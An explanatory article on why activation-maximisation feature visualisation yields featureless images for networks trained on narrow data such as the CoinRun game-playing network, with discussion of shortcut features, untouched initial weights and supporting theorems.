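# Why feature visualisation fails on networks trained on narrow data, and which remedies repair it

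## How a network's preferred image is computed

Feature visualisation methods use example inputs to show what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. Some examples are real images, which a researcher finds by running a collection through the network and keeping those that activate the part most strongly. Others are synthetic, usually made by activation maximisation, which starts from random noise and changes the image step by step until the part responds strongly. For classifiers trained on a million or more photographs, the synthetic images often contain recognisable things such as fur, eyes or the spots of a ladybird. For a network trained to play the video game CoinRun, the same procedure produced only clouds of colour. That network's training data contained very few kinds of visual pattern, so the narrowness of the data is the first possible cause to investigate.

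### Layers, channels and neurons

A colour image reaches a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A convolutional network turns this grid into a stack of new grids, layer after layer. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of weights, say 3 by 3 pixels and deep enough to cover all three colours. The layer slides the filter across the image. At every stop it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and in most networks replaces a negative result with zero, a step known as ReLU. For filter $k$ at grid position $(p,q)$ the result is

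$$a_{p,q,k} = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{i,j,c} w_{i,j,c,k}\; x_{sp+i,\;sq+j,\;c}\Big)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $c$ runs over the colours, and the stride $s$ is the number of pixels between one stop and the next.

The number $a_{p,q,k}$ is an activation. A neuron is one filter at one position, and a channel is the grid of all neurons that share a filter, in effect a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer takes these channels as input, just as the first layer took the image's colours.

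A neuron's receptive field is the region of the original image that can affect its activation, and it grows with depth. The network in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, by Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), classifies microscope images. Its first layer has 3 by 3 filters, so each neuron there has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. The filters move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which turns an image of 128 by 128 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64. If another 3 by 3 filter is applied to that grid, it covers neurons whose patches start two pixels apart, so its receptive field is 7 by 7 pixels. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring neurons into their maximum or average, widen the field further. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and later layers to more complex features, as the textbook chapter *Learned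 Features* describes. After the convolutional layers come fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and then the outputs, which in a classifier are one score per class.

### The objective and the gradient step

Let $x$ now stand for the whole image and $f(x)$ for the activation of interest. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search is for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

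Without a constraint on the image, this problem has no solution in the simplest case. In the first layer, before the ReLU, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and doubling the contrast of an image that matches the filter doubles $w \cdot x$, so the activation can grow without limit. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), the report that gave activation maximisation its name, therefore fixed the image's magnitude, $\lVert x \rVert = \rho$. The first-layer solution is then $x^* = \rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert$, a scaled copy of the filter. Deeper layers have no such formula, so the image has to be found by iterative search.

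It does so with the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$, which holds one number for every pixel and colour: how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains networks, computes all of these numbers in a single backward pass. The update is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x f(x)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights; here the weights are fixed and the image moves.

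Nothing in the update keeps a pixel between 0 and 1. One cure is a clamp, which after each step sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The other is to search over unbounded numbers $u$ and compute the image as $x = \sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) bounds its pixels by such a mapping. The two behave a little differently. A clamped pixel can sit exactly on a bound, whereas with the sigmoid the gradient picks up a factor $x(1-x)$, so that a pixel slows down as it nears 0 or 1 and never quite arrives. With the clamp, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

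```
x = random noise, every value between 0 and 1
repeat N times:
    a = f(x)                # forward pass: read the chosen activation
    g = gradient of a in x  # backward pass: one number per pixel and colour
    x = x + eta * g         # small step uphill
    x = clamp(x, 0, 1)      # return stray values to the nearest bound
return x
```

The bounds are optional. Erhan and colleagues tried holding the pixels of their digit images to this range and got worse results. They argued that a picture meant to show a filter need not be a valid image, and instead rescaled $x$ after each step to the average magnitude of the training examples. The bounds make sense for someone who wants a colour picture that a screen can display and the network could in principle receive.

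A unit's activation generally has many local maxima, so the image the search finds can depend on the starting noise. Erhan and colleagues tested this with nine random starts per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks had only three hidden layers, and the result does not carry over to large classifiers, where a single unit can respond to several quite different things and a single run generally shows one of them.

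### What to maximise

The simplest target is one neuron, but only the pixels in its receptive field receive any gradient, so the rest of the image stays as noise. Maximising the sum of a channel over all positions fills the whole image with whatever the filter responds to. The target can also be a direction in activation space, which is a combination of channels with weights $v_k$, $f(x) = \sum_{p,q,k} v_k\, a_{p,q,k}$. "Unit" here means any of these three targets.

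Directions matter because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) found a neuron in GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Random directions in the same network often looked meaningful too, but less often than single neurons did. More recent work tends to learn its directions. *SALVE* (2025) takes them from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few features, and runs activation maximisation on those features.

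The target can also be an output, which for a classifier is the score $S_c$ of a class $c$. It is better to use this score than the probability $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$, which the final softmax step computes from the scores. A search can raise $P_c$ by lowering the scores of all the other classes, without adding anything that belongs to class $c$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave this reason for using $S_c$ in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), and they got poor pictures when they tried $P_c$. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures with $S_c$ but were less sure of the cause, since the softmax may just be hard to optimise through.

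The gradient through a hidden neuron's ReLU is zero wherever the neuron is off, so a search that starts there may not move at all. Taking $f$ to be the sum before the nonlinearity, as Erhan and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### From 2009 to the present

The 2009 experiments used small greyscale images. Simonyan and colleagues say they were the first to apply the method to classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Their network was trained on 1.2 million of these photographs, in 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image, maximised the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values, and added the average training image at the end. The results were ghostly and overlaid several aspects of an object, but a person could tell what most of them showed.

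The recipe people still use dates from 2017. Olah and colleagues represented the image as Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours and applied random shifts, scalings and rotations at every step. They ran 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. On GoogLeNet this gave a legible sequence through the layers. *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research's post announcing their article, summarises the sequence as edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

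Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used the 2017 method, with the default settings of a public implementation, to visualise directions in a photograph classifier. One direction was meant to represent "car", but its synthetic image also contained stretches of road and vegetation, which showed that the direction partly detected the usual surroundings of cars. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran a similar method for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer design without the usual convolutional layers. The images for the ladybird class showed red and black spots in all four networks, though the transformer's were more diffuse.

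### Noise on photograph classifiers

Running the bare procedure on a good photograph classifier fills the image with garish, high-frequency static, in which brightness or colour changes sharply from one pixel to the next. The network nevertheless responds very strongly to this image. Olah and colleagues report that tuning the step size does not remove the static. A long enough run brings out some of what the neuron detects, but the static obscures it.

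Part of the cause is the way gradients pass back through the layers. In a layer with filters three pixels wide and a stride of 2, the first neuron along a row covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, and the next covers pixels 2, 3 and 4. Pixel 2 therefore feeds two neurons, while pixel 3 feeds only one. In the backward pass, each pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the neurons it feeds, so, other things being equal, even pixels receive twice as much gradient as odd ones. In two dimensions, a pixel feeds 4, 2 or 1 neurons, in a checkerboard pattern that repeats every two pixels. Every step adds some of this pattern to the image, although it is unrelated to what the neuron being visualised detects. Max pooling also contributes, because it passes the gradient only to the position that held the maximum.

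The other source of noise is the network's sensitivity. Photographs consist mostly of gradual changes, but Zhu and Cangelosi point out that networks react strongly to small high-frequency alterations. The same sensitivity underlies adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of changes too slight for a person to notice. A search that only maximises activation will favour static over a picture of fur if the static scores higher. How much of the noise comes from each source is unsettled, and Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand it.

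Architecture also affects the preferred image, as a comparison in *SpiderNets*, by Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025), shows. They took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on 313 spider-related images to predict how much fear each one causes. They then used the 2017 method to generate images that maximised the predicted fear. ResNet50, an older convolutional network, gave usable pictures. ConvNeXtV2, a newer one, gave iridescent high-frequency patterns under identical settings, although it predicted fear better. The comparison is informal, since the nine ResNet pictures in the paper are those with the highest activation out of 500. Still, both networks had the same training data, so narrow data cannot explain the difference between them.

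### Real examples instead of synthetic ones

Dataset examples avoid the noise because they are real inputs. The researcher passes a few thousand inputs through the network, sorts them by the unit's activation, and looks at the highest-ranked ones, often cropped to the patch around the strongest response. Inputs lower in the ranking, which activate the unit moderately or barely, help to show where its response begins.

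In 2009, Erhan and colleagues noted that searching a dataset for the images that activate a unit most strongly leaves it unclear how many to keep, how to work out what they share, and which part of each one the unit responds to. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) found no notable pattern in the ten strongest images for an early-layer unit of SimCLR, a network trained on unlabelled images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the dataset search as the more computationally demanding of the two approaches, because every unit must be checked against many images, and warns that the dataset may not contain the informative image.

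The most serious weakness of relying on real frames is that the objects in them can be correlated. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both stand at the end of every level, so the frames that most activate a coin detector are likely to contain walls, as are those that most activate a wall detector. Real frames alone may therefore not be enough to distinguish the two detectors. Synthetic images could in principle distinguish them, because the search adds only what raises the activation. Olah and colleagues give this advantage as the main reason to use optimisation, and a user loses it when optimisation fails.

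### Narrow data

Game-playing networks usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the network acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The network's policy is the output that gives each available action a probability, and its value function is the output that estimates the total future reward from the current situation, with later rewards counting for less. Activation maximisation can target either output or any hidden unit.

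Such a network often learns from narrow data, meaning training inputs that cover few of the visual patterns possible in the input space. The video game CoinRun is a clear example. Its frames are 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and could depict almost anything at low resolution, but they show only a small stock of drawings (the player's figure, coins, saws, boxes, enemies, lava, walls), with the figure always in the centre. Similarly, a robot controller that learns from a fixed camera above one table receives images of the same arm, the same few blocks and the same lighting throughout training. More frames do not by themselves add variety. The CoinRun network trained for around two billion steps of play, compared with the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet's training set, but its frames still showed only that small stock of drawings.

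The microscope images of Park and colleagues are a third instance. The dataset has over 100,000 images of human neurons grown in culture, and its three colour channels hold fluorescent stains for cell nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes. Here activation maximisation, run on features from a sparse autoencoder, did produce images in which Park and colleagues recognised cell structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. They judged the match by eye, which is weaker evidence than predicting what a unit will respond to. Even so, the result counts against any simple rule that narrow data must ruin the picture. So does the 2009 work of Erhan and colleagues, who found interpretable patterns for third-layer units in networks trained on handwritten digits, which are also very narrow data. Those networks had learned to model their inputs as a whole, whereas a game-playing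 network needs only the information in the frame that helps it choose an action.

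## What the failure looks like on game-playing networks

The clearest case is the CoinRun network, which a research team trained in 2020 and then examined layer by layer. In the game, the player has to reach a coin at the end of each level, and the program generates a new layout for every level. The network receives one frame at a time, but two grey squares in the top left corner encode the player's velocity, so the network doesn't need memory to detect which way the player is moving. The trained network failed only about one level in 200, so poor training is unlikely to explain the poor visualisations.

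### Clouds at layer 2b

The network has five convolutional layers (1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a) followed by three fully connected layers. Layer 1a has 16 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and each of the other convolutional layers has 32 filters of 5 by 5. Pooling layers after 1a, 2b, 3a and 4a each halve the grid's width and height. If the filters move one pixel at a time, a neuron in 2b has a receptive field of 24 by 24 pixels, about a seventh of the frame.

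The team compared this network with GoogLeNet, the photograph classifier. In each layer they examined, they took the first three channels rather than hand-picked ones, and maximised the neuron at the centre of each. At the first layer, where the best image is a copy of the filter, the two networks gave comparable pictures. Deeper in, they compared layer 2b of the CoinRun network with mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows GoogLeNet's textures growing more complex up to mixed4a, where one unit has the label "Bookshelves". CoinRun's layer 2b gave only "featureless clouds of color". Towards the middle, the clouds tended to consist of extremal colours, the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are each at their minimum or maximum (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta).

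The team then varied both the search and the training:

| What they varied | What they tried | Particular result or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations | Larger and smaller jitter (random shifts of a few pixels between steps) | They considered rotation and scaling less suitable, because game frames never appear rotated or rescaled |
| Colour penalty | A penalty on the squared activations of the first layer, at several strengths | The area of extremal colour shrank, with no other benefit |
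| Objective | Matching the activations of a reference image; maximising combinations of channels | None reported |
| Image noise | Retraining with independent noise in each pixel, and with noise that varies smoothly across the image | None reported |
| Drawings | Retraining on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites | None reported |
| Adversarial training | Retraining on inputs altered to make the network err | A brief trial only |

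Overall, they concluded that nothing they tried noticeably affected the quality of the pictures. They judged this by eye and published no measurements for the separate variants, so they could have missed a slight improvement. The list also includes no penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and no generative model of game frames, and the team say they did not take adversarial training very far.

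The team designed the network to be easy to interpret, so some familiar causes of bad pictures do not apply here. They made each pooling window as wide as its stride, so the windows do not overlap and add no checkerboard to the gradient. They also replaced max pooling with L2 pooling, which combines all four values in a window through their squares and gives each a share of the gradient. To make all information pass through every layer, they removed the residual connections, which in many networks carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. A network with overlapping pooling windows or long strides may well have these artefacts in addition to the failure described here.

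Layer 2b does contain recognisable features. Using real frames instead of synthetic ones, the team found directions in this layer that picked out coins, saws and the edges of boxes and platforms. Each direction was close to a single channel, so these were much the same kind of unit as those in the failed searches.

The team also tested one of these features, the saw feature, by editing the weights so that the next layer no longer received it. Over 10,000 levels, the share lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed. The original network lost 32.20% of levels to saws when they were made invisible, so it must have other ways of detecting them. Still, layer 2b contains a feature that clearly matters to the network's play, and the gradient search does not find it.

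### Atari networks

The CoinRun team described feature visualisation as having struggled on Atari games before them. The earlier results are more mixed than that.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, released trained networks for 55 Atari games and tools for examining them. The networks take the four most recent frames, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, and have three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer and the outputs. The synthetic images came from DQN, which estimates each action's Q-value (the future reward to expect after taking it), and Rainbow, a stronger variant whose outputs give the probabilities of different amounts of reward. For most images, the researchers used jitter alone. For some, they added a total variation penalty, which discourages differences between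 neighbouring pixels, and a penalty that pushes irrelevant pixels to zero.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the synthetic images for the first layer resembled edge detectors. Such and colleagues read the third-layer images as showing particular styles of object, or things that blink from one frame to the next. They had tuned the penalties by hand to get better images, which makes the result less impressive. Real frames supported the blinking interpretation for one Rainbow neuron, whose synthetic image contained blinking objects. It responded most when the submarine was blinking, just before it ran out of oxygen. Another Rainbow neuron responded most when the submarine neared the surface, which was not apparent from its synthetic image. In Pong, the third-layer images contained vertical lines and small blobs that resembled balls.

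Readable images were rarer in later layers. Of the first three fully connected neurons in a Rainbow network trained on Freeway, a game about crossing a road, one seemed to capture the lanes. A Rainbow output neuron for Seaquest produced an image with a recognisable seabed and submarine positions, but neither maximising nor minimising the DQN outputs produced anything comparable.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report a more complete failure. They trained a double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects for overestimated Q-values, for two million steps, also on grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels. They first tried a published method that smooths the updates to the image, then total variation, Gaussian blurring, and random jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping. All gave similarly bad images, far from any state the game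 could produce. They concluded that the features such networks learn are too simple to rebuild a meaningful frame, and turned to a generative model of game frames instead.

This attempt is valuable because it covers several remedies missing from the CoinRun list, but it does not settle how widespread the failure is. Rupprecht and colleagues mention the remedies in a few lines, do not give the settings for each, and are proposing a competing method. They also describe the search as maximising an output, and Such and colleagues failed on DQN outputs too. The two papers' findings are therefore more consistent than their tone suggests, because the readable Atari images came mainly from convolutional layers and from Rainbow.

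The two papers also use different standards for the image. Rupprecht and colleagues wanted something close to a real game state. The other, more lenient standard requires only that the image show what a unit responds to, even if the image is an impossible game frame. An image of fur from a photograph classifier is useful in this way, though it isn't a realistic photograph. The CoinRun clouds fail even by the more lenient standard.

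### Robot arms and brain scans

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, studied networks that steer a simulated robot arm towards a red target. The input was a 64 by 64 colour image from one camera, the same size as a CoinRun frame and arguably less varied. Some networks were trained with random colours and textures, and others with the simulator's plain visuals. All had only two convolutional layers.

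Even the networks trained with plain visuals had edge detectors in the first layer and larger patterns in the second, many of them red for one of the two arms. When Dai and colleagues maximised the value function or the policy outputs, they got images with some overall structure that they called "largely uninterpretable". For the arm with the red second-layer patterns, training with plain visuals also made these output images mostly red. High-frequency patterns from the strided convolutions remained despite both blurring and jitter.

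However, these searches ran for only 20 steps, each moving the image a distance of 0.1, so the gradient steps could move it by at most 2 in total. Spread evenly over 12,288 pixel values, that changes each value by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The searches may have stopped before large areas could reach extreme colours. The results from the robot networks therefore don't clearly contradict those from CoinRun, though they do suggest that narrow data leave the shallowest layers readable.

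Brain scans are another kind of narrow data. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) describes the images from the unregularised method as "not insightful" and adds penalties for that reason. This is weak evidence about narrow data, since the unregularised method also produces static on photograph classifiers. A failure is informative about narrow data only if the usual remedies fail too.

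### Whether anyone has repeated the CoinRun test

No published work appears to have repeated the CoinRun test by searching over pixels to excite hidden units in that network or a close copy. This is a little surprising, because the team released the weights, the code and a notebook, and also networks for all 16 games in Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. Later researchers have mostly studied such networks by other means.

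The nearest attempt is *Saliency as causality*, an undated and unfinished draft about a CoinRun network that does have memory. Its method trains a second network to simulate the game, then searches over the simulator's internal variables for sequences of play that strongly excite a chosen neuron. The researchers replaced the game's backgrounds with plain black, which made it easier to simulate. Most of the memory neurons remained hard to interpret. Combinations of neurons looked more meaningful, but the draft has placeholder letters where it should name what they represent. The search covers only the simulator's variables, so the result does not show whether a search over pixels could work.

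*Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues from the same project, explains why game-playing networks are a hard case. Such a network may use memory to coordinate its actions over time. It may also store information in the game itself, but gradients cannot pass through the game's program, and unrealistic images destroy the stored information. These obstacles make behaviour over many frames hard to explain, but they cannot explain the 2020 clouds, because that network had no memory and the activation of a neuron in layer 2b depends on the current frame alone.

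Others have turned to real frames or to interventions:

- Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, identified eleven channels that track the location of the goal in a Procgen maze. They could partly steer the network by changing those channels.
- Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, grouped frames by the features they produced in networks for CoinRun and three other Procgen games. For CoinRun they used nearly 25,000 frames.
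- *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five CoinRun agents by means of attention maps and an analysis of their internal representations.

These studies add to the evidence that game-playing networks have features worth finding. They do not show whether activation maximisation could find them, so the 2020 result is still the only evidence on this question for CoinRun.

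### Telling this failure from other faults

A featureless picture can also come from a bug, a bad step size or a unit that never responds. The reported cases and the mechanics of the search suggest these checks:

- Depth: in this failure the first layer still gives edges or simple patches of colour, and the pictures dissolve a few layers later under comparable settings. A badly wrong learning rate or a bug usually ruins the first layer too. Running the same code on a photograph classifier is a useful second control.
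- Texture: ordinary noise is fine-grained, either static or a checkerboard whose spacing matches the network's strides. Blurring and jitter weaken it, and some pattern usually comes through. The CoinRun clouds were broad and smooth, and changing the jitter did not give them structure. Networks with grey inputs cannot show the colours, so there the equivalent would be large areas of plain black or white.
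- The activation during the search: if the step size is too small, the activation barely rises, and if it is too large, it jumps about. In this failure it should climb steadily, probably beyond its highest value on real frames, while the picture stays featureless. If a unit is off at the start and receives no gradient, code that divides the gradient by its length divides by zero, which can leave a blank or black picture.
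- Response to real frames: a dead unit stays at zero on a few thousand varied frames, whereas a unit with this failure responds strongly to some of them, often to the same object. The picture alone cannot establish that a unit is dead. Dai and colleagues found a first-layer filter whose image was almost black, yet switching that filter off cut the robot's success rate from 81% to 72%.

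## Why the search leaves the data the network learned from

The clouds from layer 2b probably excite its units more strongly than the saws and coins in real frames do. Training shapes the network's behaviour only on game frames. A search that starts from noise is far from those frames, and nothing in the basic update moves it towards them. This does not yet explain why the units respond so strongly to images unlike the frames.

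### Shortcuts

The CoinRun team suspect that the game demands little visual skill. A saw contains a few pixels whose colours and arrangement occur nowhere else in the game, so a network can recognise saws by those pixels and ignore the rest of the drawing. Such a cue is a shortcut that works only on the training data, because in images from outside the game the same cue can appear in almost anything.

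Two mistakes on real frames fit this account. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. The coin feature responded to it, and the value function, which here roughly estimates the chance of finishing the level, jumped from 95% to 98% for one step. In another, the player's grey-blue figure crouched against a mottled background, and the value function fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the saw feature responded to the figure. The team also used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that contributed to it. In one frame, ten position-feature pairs accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution. One would expect this if a few pixels identify each object, but the team hand-picked the frame, and it may have contained few objects that mattered.

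Some theory supports this idea. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) studied two-class tasks in which a simple threshold on one input coordinate separates the classes, while at least one other coordinate separates them by a more complicated rule. They proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if its training converges, comes to depend only on the simple coordinate. The proof assumes that the coordinates are independent within each class, which is false of neighbouring pixels, and it does not cover convolutions or reinforcement learning. However, they also found that networks trained on real photographs depended on only a few directions in the input.

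Their definition of this dependence doubles as a test. Let $P$ project an input onto a few directions and $P_\perp$ onto all the others. If

$$f(Px_1 + P_\perp x_2) \approx f(x_1)$$

for any two real inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the network ignores everything outside those few directions. On a game, the simplest choice of $P$ keeps a small block of pixels. One can paste the middle of a saw into a frame without saws, check that the saw unit still responds, and shrink the block until it stops. If four or five pixels are enough, the unit has a shortcut.

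Shortcuts alone would not produce clouds, though. If a unit responded to only a few pixels, the others would receive no gradient, and the search would leave them as noise around a small, sharp cluster of colour. The clouds are broad and smooth, so something must also make the unit sensitive to pixels that hardly matter in the game.

### Features too simple to rebuild a frame

Rupprecht and colleagues attributed their poor Atari pictures to the simplicity of the features. This could explain the missing scenery, since a search through a network cannot recover what the network never learned to represent. But it explains the clouds poorly, because a simple feature should give a simple picture, as first-layer filters do. A unit that detects the edge of a box, for example, should at least produce an edge.

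In the same paper, Rupprecht and colleagues also blame the search itself. They describe a search from random noise as "too unconstrained", so that it often ends in a fooling example, an image that strongly activates the network but is far from any state of the game. Better constraints on the image might be enough to fix this, whereas if the features are too simple, any extra detail has to come from somewhere other than the network.

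A crude drawing can help to distinguish a simple feature from a search that has left the training data. For a saw unit, one would replace the saw with a plain grey disc and compare the unit's activation on the real saw, the disc and the synthesised picture. If the disc activates the unit about as strongly as the saw does, the feature is simple. If the synthesised picture activates it far more strongly than either, the search has found something the game never contained, which can happen even when the feature is simple.

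### Weights that training never changes

One reason a unit can respond to patterns absent from its training data is that its weights for those patterns still have their random initial values. For example, a linear unit $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$ that takes a CoinRun frame as input has one weight for each of the frame's 12,288 values. Suppose that 12,000 of these inputs are zero in every training frame, and that the initial weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.01. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, since $\partial L/\partial w_j = (\partial L/\partial f)\, x_j$, where $L$ is the training loss. The weights on the 12,000 zero inputs therefore never change, and they don't affect the unit's output during training because they are always multiplied by zero.

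Now let a search vary all the inputs between -1 and 1. The best value for $x_j$ is 1 where $w_j$ is positive and -1 where it is negative, so each silent input adds $|w_j|$ to the activation. The average size of a normally distributed weight is about 0.8 standard deviations, and together the silent inputs add

$$0.8 \times 0.01 \times 12{,}000 = 96.$$

A learned weight of size 1 adds 1 to the score, so a learned shortcut made of ten such weights adds 10. The leftover weights add almost ten times as much as the shortcut.

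With 288 learned weights of size 1, the learned part would contribute more to the score, 288 against 96. But the picture would hardly improve, because every input with a non-zero weight in a linear unit ends up at one of its bounds. About 98% of the values in the image would still be random.

The optimiser matters too. Under plain gradient ascent from a blank image, an input with a weight of 1 reaches its bound about a hundred times sooner than an input with a weight of 0.01, so an image from early in the search shows almost only the learned part. Adam, the optimiser in the 2017 recipe, removes most of that difference because it divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient. Someone whose visualisations fail can try plain gradient steps and save the intermediate images, which takes almost no effort.

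### The theorem

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for a network with a hidden layer,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i^\top x),$$

which has $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons. They assume the following:

- The training inputs lie exactly in a linear subspace $P$ of dimension $d-\ell$. That leaves $\ell$ off-data directions, along which no training input ever varies.
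- Each first-layer weight starts as a random number with variance $1/d$. For 12,288 inputs that is a standard deviation of 0.009, close to the value in the linear example.
- Gradient descent, with or without random batches, trains only the first layer on a two-class task. The output weights $u_i$ stay at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$.

Take any input $x_0$ in $P$, and let $k$ be the number of hidden neurons that are active there. Then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the initial weights,

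$$\left\lVert \Pi_{P^\perp} \nabla_x N(x_0) \right\rVert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where $\Pi_{P^\perp}$ keeps only the off-data part of the gradient. The reason is the same as for the linear unit. For a training input $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a number times $x$ itself. Every update therefore moves $w_i$ within $P$, and its off-data part keeps its initial value exactly.

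With $d = 12{,}288$, $\ell = 12{,}000$ and half the neurons active, the bound is 0.49, which is large. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) notes that real inputs typically lie a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$ apart, so a gradient of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, here about 0.009, is enough to move the output from one class to the other. This comparison ignores constant factors, but the bound is about fifty times larger, which leaves room for them.

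A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that the output keeps rising further out. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that moving inputs throughout $P$ forwards or backwards along the same off-data direction flips their classification, usually after a short distance. The proof requires many more off-data directions than neurons, $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$. For the dimensions above, the network can have at most 24 hidden neurons. They regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

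The assumption about the data is also only roughly true of real images. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 values each, Melamed and colleagues found that 216 principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) hold 95% of the variance. The rest is spread thinly over the remaining directions, so training does act on the weights there. Varied photographs also lie mostly along a few directions, so low dimension alone cannot explain the difference between CoinRun and the photograph classifiers.

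*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) provides evidence from less idealised training. Belrose and Scherlis trained both layers of a small network on handwritten digits and calculated how a slight change in the initial weights would alter the final ones. Along about 3,000 of the 4,810 directions in weight space, training left the change almost intact. Shifting the trained weights along these directions hardly changed predictions on new digits, but it clearly changed predictions on digits with inverted colours. It changed predictions on white noise about as much as shifts along other directions did. When they trained the network on white noise instead of digits, they found almost no such directions. Shuffling the digit labels made little difference.

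So the training images, much more than the task, determined which weights stayed as they were. Belrose and Scherlis found a similar spectrum in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, but did not test the effect on that network's outputs.

Weight penalties and small initial weights both shrink the leftovers, which makes them candidate cures.

### Small patches and early layers

The theorem does not apply directly to convolutional networks. A first-layer filter in the CoinRun network covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers, and is applied to thousands of different patches in every frame. Even in one game, those patches may well vary in all 147 directions. A single dot on a plain background, seen at each of the 49 positions in three suitably different colours, would be enough. If the patches do vary in all 147 directions, no direction is entirely absent from the data, and training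 can change every part of a first-layer filter.

What happens to directions that are rare but not absent? Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, worked this out for a simplified convolutional network without ReLUs. They took the principal components $u_i$ of the training patches and measured $\lambda_i$, the typical size of the patches along each component, and $e_i$, the typical size of the filters along it. After $t$ training steps of size $\eta$, and with the constants gathered into $C$,

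$$e_i = C\,\frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\lambda_i} + \xi_i$$

where $\xi_i$ is what remains of the initial weights. For a component that never occurs, the first term vanishes and only the leftover $\xi_i$ is there. For a rare component, the first term is small early in training and grows in proportion to $t$. After very long training it approaches $C/\lambda_i$, so the rarest components get the largest weights.

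On real patches those large weights are harmless, because they multiply small variations. But a search can make a rare component much stronger than it ever was in training, and each unit of increase raises the activation more than the same increase in a common component would. Long training on narrow data could therefore leave a network very sensitive to rare patterns even where it has no untouched weights. The formula alone can't tell us how far along this curve the CoinRun network's training went. It matched the filters of real photograph and face classifiers with correlations of 0.9 or more, but Chowers and Weiss did not test it on any games.

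They also froze the first layer of several photograph classifiers at its random initial weights and trained the rest. In the deeper networks, accuracy barely changed. The task evidently constrains the first layer very little, because later layers can compensate for almost any set of filters. This is relevant to the CoinRun team's suggestion that a lack of variety in the simplest patterns could spoil the pictures at every depth. The gradient for a deep unit passes back through the first layer and reaches the pixels as a weighted sum of that layer's filters, so any odd pattern in those filters enters the picture of every later unit.

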